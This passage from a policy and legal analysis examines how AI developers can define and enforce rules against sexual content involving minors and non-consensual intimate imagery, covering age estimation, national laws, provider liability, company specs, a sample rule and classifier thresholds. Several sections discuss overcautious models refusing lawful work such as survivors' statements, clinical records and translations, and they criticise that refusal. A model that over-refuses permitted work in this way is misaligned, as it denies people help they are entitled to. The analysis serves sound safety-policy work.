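Small changes to a picture can also change the estimated age. NIST ran its algorithms on self-portraits that one man took almost every day for a decade. Rijo reports that even the most stable algorithm's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. Estimates for two images of the same invented character could easily fall on different sides of eighteen because of the lighting. NIST also uses mostly front-facing photographs, whereas a generated subject may be looking away or have no visible face.

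These figures are also hard to apply to invented people, because NIST (2026) defines error as the difference between the estimated age and the actual age, and an invented person has no actual age. The legal question is how old the subject looks, so it is better to compare the software's estimates with those of human viewers. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* makes this comparison for one set of photographs of real people. The model's average error was 4.75 years against their true ages, but 4.22 years against the ages viewers gave them. Age-estimation software may therefore be somewhat better suited to generated images than its usual scores suggest.

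Viewers disagree, though. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) describes apparent age as subjective and often biased. A developer can ask many people to judge a picture and average their answers, but a jury looking at the same picture may still reach a different conclusion.

Even broad age groups can be hard to judge from an image. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight image generators for subjects in several age groups and checked whether software put each face in the right one. Most mistakes were between neighbouring groups, which did little harm to a study of overall demographics because such errors tend to average out. But "teenager" (10 to 19) and "young" (20 to 39) were neighbouring groups, and a mistake between them could decide whether an image is lawful.

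### Does it look real?

An output usually contains most of the evidence needed to apply a test of realism, because realism is a property of the picture. People are bad at spotting AI-generated images, which makes the test easier to apply. If ordinary viewers can't tell an output from a photograph, it probably looks like a photograph in the legal sense, whether or not its subject exists.

The US definition of "indistinguishable" depends on what an ordinary person would conclude, and the English test depends on whether the image appears to be a photograph. A classifier for realism should therefore be trained on people's judgements of how images look, not on records of how they were made. A detector of AI-generated images is unsuitable because it may pick up traces of the generator that no viewer would notice, and correctly label as AI-generated a picture that still looks completely real.

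Borderline cases remain, such as detailed paintings and computer-game graphics. The "ordinary person" test can also give different results depending on who applies it. Given how far accuracy fell with age in the study by Kim and colleagues, a juror in their sixties might accept a picture as real that a younger juror would reject.

The English rule on cartoons derived from indecent photographs can't be applied by looking at the cartoon alone, because the rule depends on the cartoon's source. The system could identify that source if the user had uploaded the original photograph.

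### Is it obscene, or does it have serious value?

A classifier can often recognise what a picture or story depicts, including sexual conduct. That helps with part of the *Miller* test, but the test also depends on community standards, and the file contains no evidence of those.

Serious value is even harder to judge, because the system may have to decide before the work exists. A novelist who asks for help with one chapter may not have written the rest. The company might see more of the book if the novelist has shared it, but it can't confirm that the passage will end up in it, because someone who wants only the explicit passage could describe the same book.

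A classifier trained on past verdicts would not be a reliable test for obscenity, because the material that reaches court is unlikely to be representative and a different community might judge the same material differently. A score for explicitness is more practical, as long as nobody mistakes it for a legal finding. Explicit material can have serious value, and most of what a company would block using such a score may be lawful.

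### Was there consent?

As in the Grok study, there is usually nothing but the user's word to go on.

A company could get better evidence of consent when users say they are editing pictures of themselves. Age-verification services commonly use what Rijo calls liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera and not a printed photograph or a replayed video. A company could use a similar check to compare the user with the person in an upload. A match would support the user's claim, but it wouldn't show that nobody was pressuring them. The check also couldn't help when the picture shows someone else who had agreed.

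Nor can a company know whether someone will later publish the picture without consent, perhaps on a different service months afterwards.

### Which tests can become rules

The table sorts the tests by where a company can find evidence while its system is handling a request. A court may later have better evidence on all of them.

| Legal test | Visible in the output? | Visible in the request or upload? | Who has the best evidence? |
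|---|---|---|---|
| The subject exists | No, apart from well-known people | Sometimes, if there is a photograph or a name | Police, people who know the subject, sometimes the user |
| The subject is identifiable | Only with a reference to compare | Sometimes, for the same reasons | People who know the subject |
| Recorded age | No | Rarely; a user may claim it | Official records |
| Stated age | Yes in text, sometimes in images | Often | The company and the user |
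| Apparent age | Yes, with errors | An upload may help | Ordinary viewers |
| Realism | Yes, usually | An upload may show what an image derives from | Ordinary viewers |
| Obscenity or serious value | Only what the work depicts | Some of its purpose and context | A jury |
| Consent | No | Only as a claim | The person shown |

A model can apply tests of apparent age, stated age and realism more or less as the law expresses them, because it can observe these things. It will still make mistakes. The English ban on pseudo-photographs relies mainly on these tests, so a model could follow it more closely than Japan's ban, which requires a child who exists or once existed.

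The other tests need observable substitutes. To judge whether the person depicted exists and is identifiable, a system can check whether the request names a real person or includes what looks like a photograph of one. Apparent age can replace recorded age, and the type of sexual content can replace obscenity. Consent has no good general substitute. A company can verify it in a few cases, or avoid the question by refusing to make any intimate images of real people.

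These substitutes would block some material that the law allows and miss some that it covers. Treating every realistic subject who looks under eighteen as a child would block some images of young-looking adults, and some wholly virtual images that *Free Speech Coalition* protects. Relying on names and uploads would miss a user who accurately describes a neighbour without saying she is real.

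## Writing the rule for a model

A developer that accepts these substitutes still has to decide how much to ban. It can follow local law in each country, adopt the strictest law everywhere, ban content by its observable features whether or not the subject is real, or grade content by realism and medium. The choice determines how much lawful expression the model refuses to produce and how much legal risk the developer takes on.

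### Local law and the strictest law

A model that followed local law would refuse only what that law required it to refuse. A user in Japan could get drawings that a user in Australia could not, and each country's legislature would still decide what is allowed there. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule of this kind. The model should stay within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. If local law makes the model leave out something that OpenAI would otherwise allow, the model has to tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

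OpenAI adds local law to a fixed set of prohibitions, which works better than relying on local law alone. The law depends on facts that a model cannot observe, and it changes often. For example, England and Wales brought two relevant offences into force in 2026. An open-weight model also has no fixed location, since the same file can run in Tokyo or Sydney.

The user and the company can also be in different legal positions in the same country. In Germany a person may keep a sexual cartoon of an invented child but may not distribute it. A company that checked only whether its customer could lawfully keep the picture might commit an offence by supplying it.

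No country has the strictest law on every point. Australia has the broadest rules on drawings and written fiction. Sweden has the broadest definition of a child, because it includes people over eighteen whose puberty is not complete. England and Wales criminalize creating fake intimate images of adults, but US federal law does not. A policy that combined the strictest part of each law would avoid having to determine where users are, and would make outputs less likely to become illegal when they cross a border, but it would ban more than any of these countries does.

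It would also keep the bans but drop the exceptions that make them tolerable. Australian courts consider a text's literary and educational merit before finding it offensive. A model that copied the Australian definition without that step could refuse to help with a novel like the one by Yvan Godbout, whom a Quebec court acquitted.

### Observable features and degrees of realism

Under a ban based on observable features, a model checks how old the subject looks, what age the text gives and whether the content is sexual. It does not have to establish whether the child exists. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a general reason for such rules. A model can rely only on what is observable in the conversation, which rarely shows the user's full situation or intentions, or what will happen to the output. A specific rule also makes the model more consistent across similar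 requests.

A simple argument for ignoring whether the child is real compares expected harms. Let *L* be the harm of refusing a lawful request, *H* the harm of producing a sexual image of a real child, and *p* the chance that the child is real. Refusing does less expected harm when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *L*, the model should refuse whenever *p* exceeds 1%.

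This argument is strong when the user has uploaded a photograph. It is weaker for a photorealistic face generated from a general description, and it hardly applies to an obvious cartoon character. A company that also bans cartoons needs another reason, such as the criminal law of the countries where it operates or its own standards for what it will make.

The main drawback of the ban is that it would cover lawful expression, including photorealistic images that the law allows and drawings that are legal to own in Sweden. A company can answer that a private business may decline to produce lawful speech, just as a publisher may turn down a manuscript.

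That answer is legally correct, but it doesn't show that the refusal is a good idea. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, like basic internet infrastructure, and says this is why it imposes only the absolute rules it considers necessary. A novelist rejected by one publisher can try another, but the largest AI companies have similar rules on this subject. The loss is still limited, because the novelist can write the scene without a model and use one for the rest of the book.

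A rule that varied with realism and medium would preserve more of this expression. A model might refuse all photorealistic sexual images of children, refuse only some drawings, and restrict written fiction the least. The EU directive and German law on possession take a similar approach.

It has practical drawbacks, though. Some pictures fall between the grades, and a drawing may derive from a photograph of a real child. The company would also need exceptions for England, Canada, Australia and any other country that bans possessing some drawings, so it would again be following local law.

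For a general-purpose model that people use in many countries, observable features are probably the best basis for a rule about children. Realism can still affect how severely the company responds to a violation. A rule about adults has to depend on whether the subject is real, so the model must rely on evidence such as names and uploaded photographs.

### Why the user's rights do not protect the provider

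*Anderegg*, *Sharpe* and the EU directive all allow some exceptions for people who make or keep material privately, but none of them helps a company that generates images for users much. The company makes the image on its own servers, not in the user's home, and delivers it to somebody else. A prosecutor could describe those acts as production and distribution, and even the defendant in *Anderegg* still faces a production charge.

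A US company's strongest defence would usually be that it did not know about the illegal images, since laws in this area generally require knowledge and no employee sees most outputs. That defence would become harder to maintain if the company learned that its model regularly produced such images and changed nothing.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined the provider's position in Germany in more detail. Prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and legal scholars separately assessed a set of scenarios, then discussed them until they agreed. The base scenario was a general-purpose model that anyone could download and use to make realistic images, and the others varied features such as the model's purpose, moderation and whether users could share results.

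Liability for assisting a user who generates CSAM requires intent, so carelessness is not enough. But a person who foresees that users will commit the crime and accepts that risk may have the necessary intent. Several precautions that a developer might rely on turned out to offer little protection:

- A ban in the terms of use does not prevent liability. It may even help the prosecution, because it shows that the provider foresaw the problem.
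- Limiting the model to artistic images does not remove the risk, because the provider generally cannot tell whether a user plans to distribute them.
- Hosting the model abroad does not take it outside German law, which applies if the user or the provider acts in Germany. Prosecutors can also pursue CSAM offences that foreigners commit entirely in other countries.
- If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to that person, but the original developer may still be responsible.

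Good moderation protects a provider much better. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a provider is unlikely to be liable for assisting if state-of-the-art safeguards have reduced the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. The safeguards have to meet that standard when the user gains access to the model. For a downloadable model, that is when the user downloads it, which may be years after publication. For an online service, it is at every request, so the company has to keep updating how it enforces its rule.

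The company's position gets worse if it handles the images after generating them. It is not liable for storing a user's CSAM until it actually knows about the material, but it must then remove or block the material without delay. Knowingly letting users share CSAM through the service can make the company an accomplice to distribution. If it sells users' histories knowing that they contain CSAM, prosecutors could treat the company as the main offender.

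This is an interpretation of German law that no court has tested on an AI provider, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that other German lawyers might disagree. They knew of no pending case. In an older parallel, a Munich court in 1998 gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached CSAM through the internet provider's service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but legislation gave internet providers legal certainty only in 2007.

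AI companies also try to pass some responsibility to the businesses that build on their models. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes developers responsible for ensuring that their own users comply with laws on child sexual abuse. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* requires developers to put safeguards in place. These contracts give the AI company a reason to cut off a careless customer, but they do not bind prosecutors.

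In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to cover AI-generated and altered material in their CSAM laws, clarify liability for attempts, and create a safe harbour for companies that work in good faith to prevent abuse.

### Laws aimed at the tool

Some newer laws apply to the generator itself, even if nobody can identify an illegal image it made. Mai and colleagues compare four such laws, each with a different test.

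| Law | What makes the tool unlawful | Likely position of a general-purpose image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, England and Wales | Someone made it with the intention of producing CSAM; a separate offence covers generators of NCII | Outside the offences unless there is evidence of that intention |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 | The developer or distributor's sole intent is to produce CSAM; the Act also extends to NCII | Outside, since it has other uses |
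| Tennessee HB 0769 | Its design is for the purpose of creating CSAM | Outside as released, though a specialised version might not be |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | It lets users "nudify" an identifiable person | Inside, if it does this |

Intent is hard to prove from a model file. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the English or Texan laws, and expect future cases to rely on context, such as how someone advertised the tool and where they circulated it. A model's ability to produce illegal images doesn't prove that anyone built it for that purpose. Researchers could measure how readily it produces them compared with other content, or how much a modification adds to what the original model could do. But nobody has established how much specialisation would prove intent.

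The Texas test is especially narrow because of the word "sole". A developer with any genuine second purpose can argue that the test isn't met, even if illegal use is common. Tennessee's test concerns what the tool is designed for, and it also covers people who knowingly possess or distribute such a tool.

A written content policy can help or hurt a developer, depending on the legal test for intent. In England or Texas, a ban that the developer enforces is evidence that it did not intend the model to produce CSAM. In Germany, where accepting a known risk may be enough to establish intent, an unenforced ban could be evidence against the people responsible for the model.

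Minnesota's law applies to anyone who owns or controls a service that lets users nudify an identifiable person, does it for them, or advertises that it can, regardless of the developer's purpose. The law exempts tools that require a human creator to apply substantial individual technical or artistic skill. This exception probably protects traditional editing software, which takes practice to use, but is much less likely to protect a chatbot that edits photographs on request.

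The function test covers even services that claim an innocent purpose, and there seem to be many. Mai and colleagues cite a study of 155 face-swapping services in which about 70% complied with requests for nude images. The test's weakness is that ordinary photo editors commonly use the same editing operations. A company can't remove the capability without damaging the product, so it has to control what the product does with pictures of people. Under this test, the rule about outputs matters more than any stated purpose.

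It is also unclear whether a model could count as an illegal image. Guidance in England and the United States treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. A compressed file plainly fits because it contains one particular picture. A model's parameters record general patterns from many pictures, so they are comparable to a compressed file only if someone can recover a specific image from them. Memorisation research suggests this is uncommon, but most of it concerns large general models, and Mai and colleagues regard the question as open for small specialised add-ons.

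### What companies have published

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec makes sexual content involving minors the only category that the model must never produce. The ban applies "whether fictional or real", and also covers changes to material that the user supplies. It is a "root" rule, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override it. OpenAI's example is a request for a sexual story about a high-school freshman and a teacher. The model should refuse, but may offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

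The rule is based on observable features, and the example shows that a school year can establish a character's age. But the rule sets no age limit of its own, does not define "sexual content", and does not cover conflicts between a character's appearance and stated age.

OpenAI's exception lets the model discuss the subject in educational contexts and in accounts of personal harm, but only if the treatment is not graphic. OpenAI separately lets the model translate or summarise sensitive material that a user provides, but not prohibited content. Suppose a lawyer asks for a translation of a witness statement that describes abuse in precise physical terms. A literal reading of the rule might require the model to refuse, even though the statement sexualises nobody and the lawyer already has it.

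OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026 with a document organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. In the 2025 version, those principles include never using the models to create CSAM. He also found the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally the same.

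His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI, in describing its method, says examples are most informative near an important boundary. A character who looks young but is described as an adult would be a better example than a clear request for sexual content about a child, which teaches the model little new.

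OpenAI also has rules for its customers, the *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. They prohibit the sexualisation of anyone under eighteen and CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". They don't define CSAM, so a reader cannot tell from the policies alone whether the term covers drawings or written fiction. The Model Spec partly fills this gap, since it applies to fictional minors.

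For adults, the policies ban "non-consensual intimate content" and the use of someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The likeness rule resembles the "indistinguishable" test in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and might not apply to an obvious fake. The ban on intimate content has no such limit, but it depends on consent, which the model usually can't check.

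Anthropic's guidance for developers says that its models may not sexualise minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay", and its usage policy defines a minor as anyone under eighteen, regardless of jurisdiction. Anthropic's models do not produce photorealistic images or video, so the ban mostly affects text. US law protects text about invented children more than depictions of them in any other medium, so this rule goes further beyond the law than a similar rule for an image generator would.

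The wording has improved. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), since replaced, required users not to "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form". A survivor's memoir depicts child abuse, as do many court judgments and social workers' reports. The word "sexualizing" in the newer guidance concerns how a text treats the child, so the guidance doesn't ban the whole subject. But neither document defines the term, and a cautious model might still refuse anything that mentions both a child and sex.

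Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. It lists generating CSAM among a few "hard constraints" that no instruction can override. These apply only in flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing. Less certain cases are left to the model's judgement. This reduces the risk of overreaction but makes the definition of CSAM important, because the term covers drawings in some countries and only real children in others.

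### Seven cases

The table applies a rule based on observable features to seven requests. The first six are for sexual images, though the case of a character with a stated adult age also covers text. The legal positions are simplified, and local law can add restrictions.

| Case | Legal position | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photograph of a real pupil | CSAM under US federal law if sexually explicit; an offence to make or possess in England and Wales if indecent and it looks like a photograph | Refuse | The upload probably shows a real child |
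| Photorealistic invented child | In the US, illegal if obscene; otherwise a defendant may have to prove that nobody used a real child. An offence to make or possess in England and Wales | Refuse | The subject looks under eighteen, and the model cannot be sure that the child is invented |
| Drawn child | Lawful in the US unless obscene; possession can be an offence in England and Wales, Australia and Canada, but not in Japan | Refuse | The subject's apparent or stated age is under eighteen |
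| Youthful-looking character with a stated adult age | In England and Wales, the impression an image gives decides the age; in the US, it depends on realism and obscenity | For an image, refuse if an ordinary viewer would see a child; for text, allow if the other details fit the stated age | A stated age does not change what a picture shows |
| Invented adult | Usually lawful to make and keep; obscenity law may restrict distribution | Outside this rule | There is no child and nobody whose consent is missing |
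| Altered photograph of a real adult | Creating it without consent is an offence in England and Wales; publishing it can be a US federal crime | Refuse | The model cannot confirm consent |
| Non-sexualised clinical, legal or survivor writing about abuse | Generally lawful | Allow | It describes abuse without sexualising anyone |

When the child is drawn, the rule gives up the most lawful expression for the least protection of an identifiable person. A company that operated only in Japan or the United States could reasonably choose a narrower rule. But for a company that operates worldwide, applying this rule everywhere avoids exposing users in Canada or England to prosecution for pictures the model made for them.

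The rule should treat a character with a stated adult age differently in images and in text. A picture is itself evidence of age, and because the model will sometimes misjudge apparent age, it will refuse some pictures of adults. In a story, the model should usually accept the stated age, unless the text otherwise portrays a child throughout. It should not treat a slight build or a youthful face as proof of childhood, because it would then refuse to write about many ordinary adults.

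The table includes the invented adult because a badly written rule could easily cover this case. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec treats erotica separately, under a rule that the company can relax. A company may decline to make any pornography, but it should do so through its policy on adult content. If it trains a model to treat all sexual material as child abuse, the model will misclassify lawful requests, and the company will overcount requests for CSAM.

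For real adults, the rule blocks some requests that the person pictured has consented to, including requests from people who want to edit pictures of themselves. A company could exempt users who verify that they are the person in the picture.

Writing about abuse is the easiest case to decide legally and possibly the one where overcautious models do the most damage. A nurse may need to record injuries precisely, and a survivor may want help organising a statement for the police. A ban on graphic detail would prevent a model from helping either of them. A better test is whether the text presents the child as an object of sexual interest, which a model can judge from the words without verifying who the user is.

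### A sample rule

A short rule based on these verdicts could read as follows.

**The model must not:**

1. produce sexual content about a minor in any medium, including fiction, roleplay and edits to material that the user supplies;
2. produce intimate imagery of a real person of any age.

**Definitions**

- A *minor* is any person or character under eighteen, in every country. The model treats a subject as a minor if the request or the content gives or clearly implies an age under eighteen. In an image, it also does so if an ordinary viewer would probably take the subject for a minor, whatever age the request gives. In text, it accepts a stated adult age unless the rest of the text portrays a child.
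- *Sexual content* depicts sexual activity or presents someone as an object of sexual interest. Any image of a nude minor also counts. A factual mention of sex or abuse does not.
- *Intimate imagery* shows a person nude, wearing only underwear, or engaged in sexual activity.
- The model treats a person as *real* if the user uploads what looks like a photograph of them, names them, or describes them as someone who exists. It also does so if the output shows a recognisable public figure.

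**The rule does not cover:**

- medical, legal, educational, journalistic or personal writing about abuse that does not sexualise the child. The model may summarise, translate or organise such writing, but must not add sexual detail;
- fiction that deals with abuse and its effects without sexual description of a child;
- sexual content about invented adults, which falls under the company's policy on adult content.

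The exclusions depend on what the content does, so a claimed purpose is not enough. Calling a sexualised story "testimony" does not bring it within the exclusion, and a survivor does not have to prove anything to get help with a factual account.

The rule leaves out obscenity, consent and whether the child is real, but people will still dispute some of its judgements. "Object of sexual interest" is less precise than a list of acts, but a list would miss the erotic poses that can make an image indecent in England. The ban on images of nude minors is deliberately crude, and would block some medical illustrations and a Renaissance painter's cherubs, neither of which is usually illegal. A company that serves hospitals or museums might want to make exceptions for them.

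The definition of intimate imagery would also prevent a shop that sells underwear from using the model to improve its own catalogue photographs. Removing underwear from the definition would solve this, but English law protects people from fake images that show them in underwear, and such images can humiliate them badly.

A refusal under this rule should not automatically lead to a report. A US company may have to report an altered photograph of a pupil to NCMEC, but it may not have to report a refused request for a cartoon or a mistaken refusal involving a young-looking adult. The company therefore needs a separate reporting procedure, with trained staff who can look at the whole conversation. Forwarding every refusal would add to the reports that do little to help investigators determine whether a child is in danger.

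## Building and testing the classifier within the law

A company that adopts a written rule like the sample one needs software to enforce it, because people cannot check every output before a user receives it. Whether an output is legal depends on the country and the date as well as on the output itself, so the simplest design, a classifier trained only to label outputs legal or illegal, soon goes out of date.

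### Separate labels

A better design gives each output several labels and then applies the written rule to them.

| Label | What the annotator decides | What the rule uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Does this depict sexual activity or present someone as an object of sexual interest? | Both bans |
| Apparent or stated age | Which age group does the subject seem to belong to, and does the text give an age? | The ban on sexual content about minors |
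| Identifiable person | Does the request name an actual person or include what looks like a photograph of one? | The ban on intimate images of real people |
| Realism | Would an ordinary viewer take this for a photograph? | How severely to respond, and any national differences |
| Context | Is this a clinical, legal or personal account? | The exclusions |

A single label forces annotators, the people who label examples for training and testing, to answer a legal question about each example. One annotator could label a drawing of a sixteen-year-old "illegal" while thinking of England, and another could label it "legal" while thinking of Germany. If the labels are separate, annotators only describe what they see, and lawyers use the descriptions to decide the legal question.

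Separate labels also make it easier to respond when the law changes. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, for example, created the English offence covering adults who pretend to be under sixteen. A company with a single label would have to find the affected examples, relabel them and retrain the classifier. With separate labels, it might only have to edit the rule, as long as the age label was detailed enough. A label with only two values, "under eighteen" and "adult", is no use for an offence with a threshold of sixteen or for the German distinction at fourteen. Four age groups (under 14, 14–15, 16–17 and adult) would cover both, though people and software will often confuse neighbouring groups.

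Some legal changes would still require new labels. The English rule on cartoons derived from indecent photographs, for example, depends on a picture's source, which none of the five labels records.

Separate labels also show what annotators disagree about. If two people disagree about whether a picture is "illegal", the cause may be how old the subject looks or whether the pose is sexual. A developer can't tell which from the single label, and so doesn't know which instructions to improve. When annotators still disagree after reading clear instructions, the developer can keep the split in their labels and train the classifier to predict what share of viewers would see a minor, such as 70%.

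Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, similarly divide the US definition of CSAM into "person under 18 years of age" and "sexually explicit conduct". They consider the first narrower and less ambiguous. In their two test sets, annotators disagreed about whether a picture showed a child in 63 of 10,000 cases and 15 of 2,000, and the researchers left these pictures out. This is common practice, but such pictures may well show people close to eighteen, the age around which a legal classifier most needs testing.

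The strongest reason for separate labels may be that a company can train classifiers for most of them on lawful data. It can train a classifier for apparent age on ordinary photographs of people of all ages, and one for sexual content on lawful material showing adults, whereas a classifier for "illegal" needs illegal examples.

Developers can then test the rule without any pictures. Four age groups and a yes-or-no answer for each of the other labels give 64 possible combinations. A lawyer can write down the correct verdict for each one, and an engineer can check that the software returns it.

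### How errors combine

A rule that requires two labels can miss more cases than either label alone, because each label can be wrong. Suppose a rule blocks an output only if it is sexual and shows a minor, and each label catches 95% of the cases it should. If the errors are independent, the rule catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the outputs it should block. The errors probably aren't independent, since a dark or blurred picture makes both judgements harder, so the developer has to measure the combined rate rather than calculate it.

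The same classifier can perform very differently for two companies, because false alarms depend on what else each service produces. If a service allows pornography with adults, the label for sexual content will correctly be positive for all of it, so any picture in which the classifier labels an adult as a minor will be wrongly blocked. On a service for family photographs, the age label will often be correctly positive, so false alarms come mostly from mistakes about sexual content.

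A rule can also accept either of two signs. The sample rule treats a subject in an image as a minor if the text gives an age under eighteen or the subject looks under eighteen. This reduces misses but adds the false alarms from both signs. Creţu and colleagues measured this trade-off when they compared more than twenty ways of finding pictures of children in training data. On the larger test set, the best method that used only the picture found 87.9% of the children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the other pictures. The best method that also used captions found 93.9% but wrongly flagged 35.0%.

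Some of those extra false alarms came from crude word matching. One list included "brat", which also appears in "celebration". A developer could avoid that mistake by matching whole words, but the general trade-off would remain.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Most classifiers learn a policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means collecting new examples. Since 2025, developers have also released classifiers that take the policy as an input. A company supplies its written rule along with the content, and the classifier checks whether the content breaks the rule. The company can change the policy by editing the rule.

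OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. Both are open-weight, read only text, and write out their reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the models received several policies at once and were scored as correct only if they gave the right label under every policy.

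| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores look poor partly because errors accumulate across policies. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would be right on all ten only 46% of the time. On two older tests, the larger model's F1 scores were 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines recall, the share of violations a classifier catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

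OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, for companies with too few examples to train on, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. The technical report says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better. It also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. A human reviewer can use the reasoning to decide what to check, but shouldn't treat it as evidence that the output broke the rule.

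Speed matters because the check comes between the user's request and the answer. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner examines. This works only if the fast classifiers have a low threshold for flagging content, since the Safety Reasoner does not check what they let through. OpenAI also sometimes lets the slower check finish after the user has received the output, which is risky for illegal images because the company may already have delivered one.

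Later systems have extended the idea. *SingGuard* (2026) handles images as well as text. Its built-in policy covers more than 80 detailed types of risk, and a company can use the whole policy, narrow or widen particular rules, or add new ones when the system runs. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of user-written rules and reports which ones a recorded interaction violates. A rule's name has no fixed meaning outside the list, so a company can rewrite "rule 3" without retraining anything. The 4-billion-parameter version classified 89.30% of cases correctly on one benchmark and 71.82% on another, so relying on any single published figure is risky.

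*Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges its policies in an editable tree. It correctly classified 93.72% of 7,033 cases as safe or unsafe, taking 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 milliseconds for the full pipeline. When it controlled what an AI agent could do, it was faster than a language model judge, but the agent completed fewer of its normal tasks.

AdaGuard and Jev-Guard were built to assess the behaviour of AI agents. Their scores are evidence that a classifier can apply a rule supplied at run time, but little evidence of how well it would estimate a subject's apparent age. Giving a classifier the policy also doesn't make a vague policy precise. If the policy doesn't define "sexual content", the classifier has to guess, much as a human annotator would.

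### Choosing a threshold

A classifier usually gives a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the system acts. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the estimated probability that an output breaks the rule, C_fp the harm from a false positive (a wrong block) and C_fn the harm from a false negative (a missed violation).

The earlier comparison of harms then gives a more general rule. Blocking is cheaper when:

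*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a wrong block, the threshold is again 1%.

Because the threshold is so low, the labels should stay as probabilities until the rule has combined them. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 90% chance of being sexual and a 40% chance of showing a minor. If the system first turns each label into a yes or no at 50%, it treats the subject as an adult and allows the picture. If it multiplies the probabilities, it gets 36%, which is far above the threshold.

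The formula also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. Among outputs that score 1%, about one in a hundred should break the rule. A classifier trained on data in which half the examples are violations will greatly overestimate the probability when violations are rare, unless the developer corrects for the difference. Some classifiers don't give a probability. Under the instructions printed in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that read a policy, one model answers only "PASS" or "FAIL", while another format uses a risk score from 0 to 100. The company can't set a threshold on a PASS or FAIL answer, and it needs to check the risk scores against real outcomes before treating a score of 36 as a 36% chance of a violation.

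### When violations are rare

Suppose a service produces one million outputs, ten of which break the rule, and its classifier catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that break the rule | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Permitted outputs | about 1,000 | about 999,000 |

Only about 1% of the classifier's flags are correct (9.9 out of roughly 1,010), even though it looks excellent. Permitted outputs are so common that even a tiny false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are violations. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

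Whether 1% precision is acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. It may be acceptable for blocking, where the company would wrongly refuse about one user request in a thousand. Under the formula, that is justified if a miss is at least about a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Human review needs a higher threshold than blocking. Each flag takes staff time, may intrude on an innocent user's privacy, and may expose a reviewer to disturbing material. A miss also does less harm if the system has already blocked the output, because the user never received it. A company might block everything above 1% but send reviewers only the cases above 10%, plus a small random sample of the rest to check that the scores are still accurate.

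Reporting someone to the authorities needs much stronger evidence, because a false report can put an innocent person under investigation and takes up investigators' time. In the example, a company that reported every flag would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Amazon's retracted reports, based on automated matches that were almost all false positives, show that this can happen on a large scale.

Review helps, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose a reviewer examines all the flags, confirms 99% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The confirmed cases would include about ten real violations and ten false alarms, so half would be mistakes. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms to about 0.1 if the two reviewers' errors were independent. But both would probably struggle with the same young-looking adults, so the improvement would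 be smaller.

These figures describe single outputs, but one user may make many requests, so a company should also count violations by account. In the study of Grok, a small group of repeat requesters was responsible for more than half of the confirmed cases.

### The US duty to report

Once a US company knows about CSAM, section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires it to report the material to NCMEC. Anthropic tells developers that the duty applies to US-based platforms with "actual knowledge of apparent CSAM". The word "apparent" suggests that a company doesn't have to identify the child or prove that a crime took place before reporting.

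It is harder to say when a company knows about material that only its software has processed. A classifier score of 2% hardly amounts to knowledge. A reviewer who opens the file and sees apparent CSAM has knowledge, and from then on the company has a legal duty. A very high score that nobody reviews falls somewhere in between. A company would be unwise to leave such files unreviewed to remain ignorant, particularly in Germany, where accepting a known risk may be enough to establish intent.

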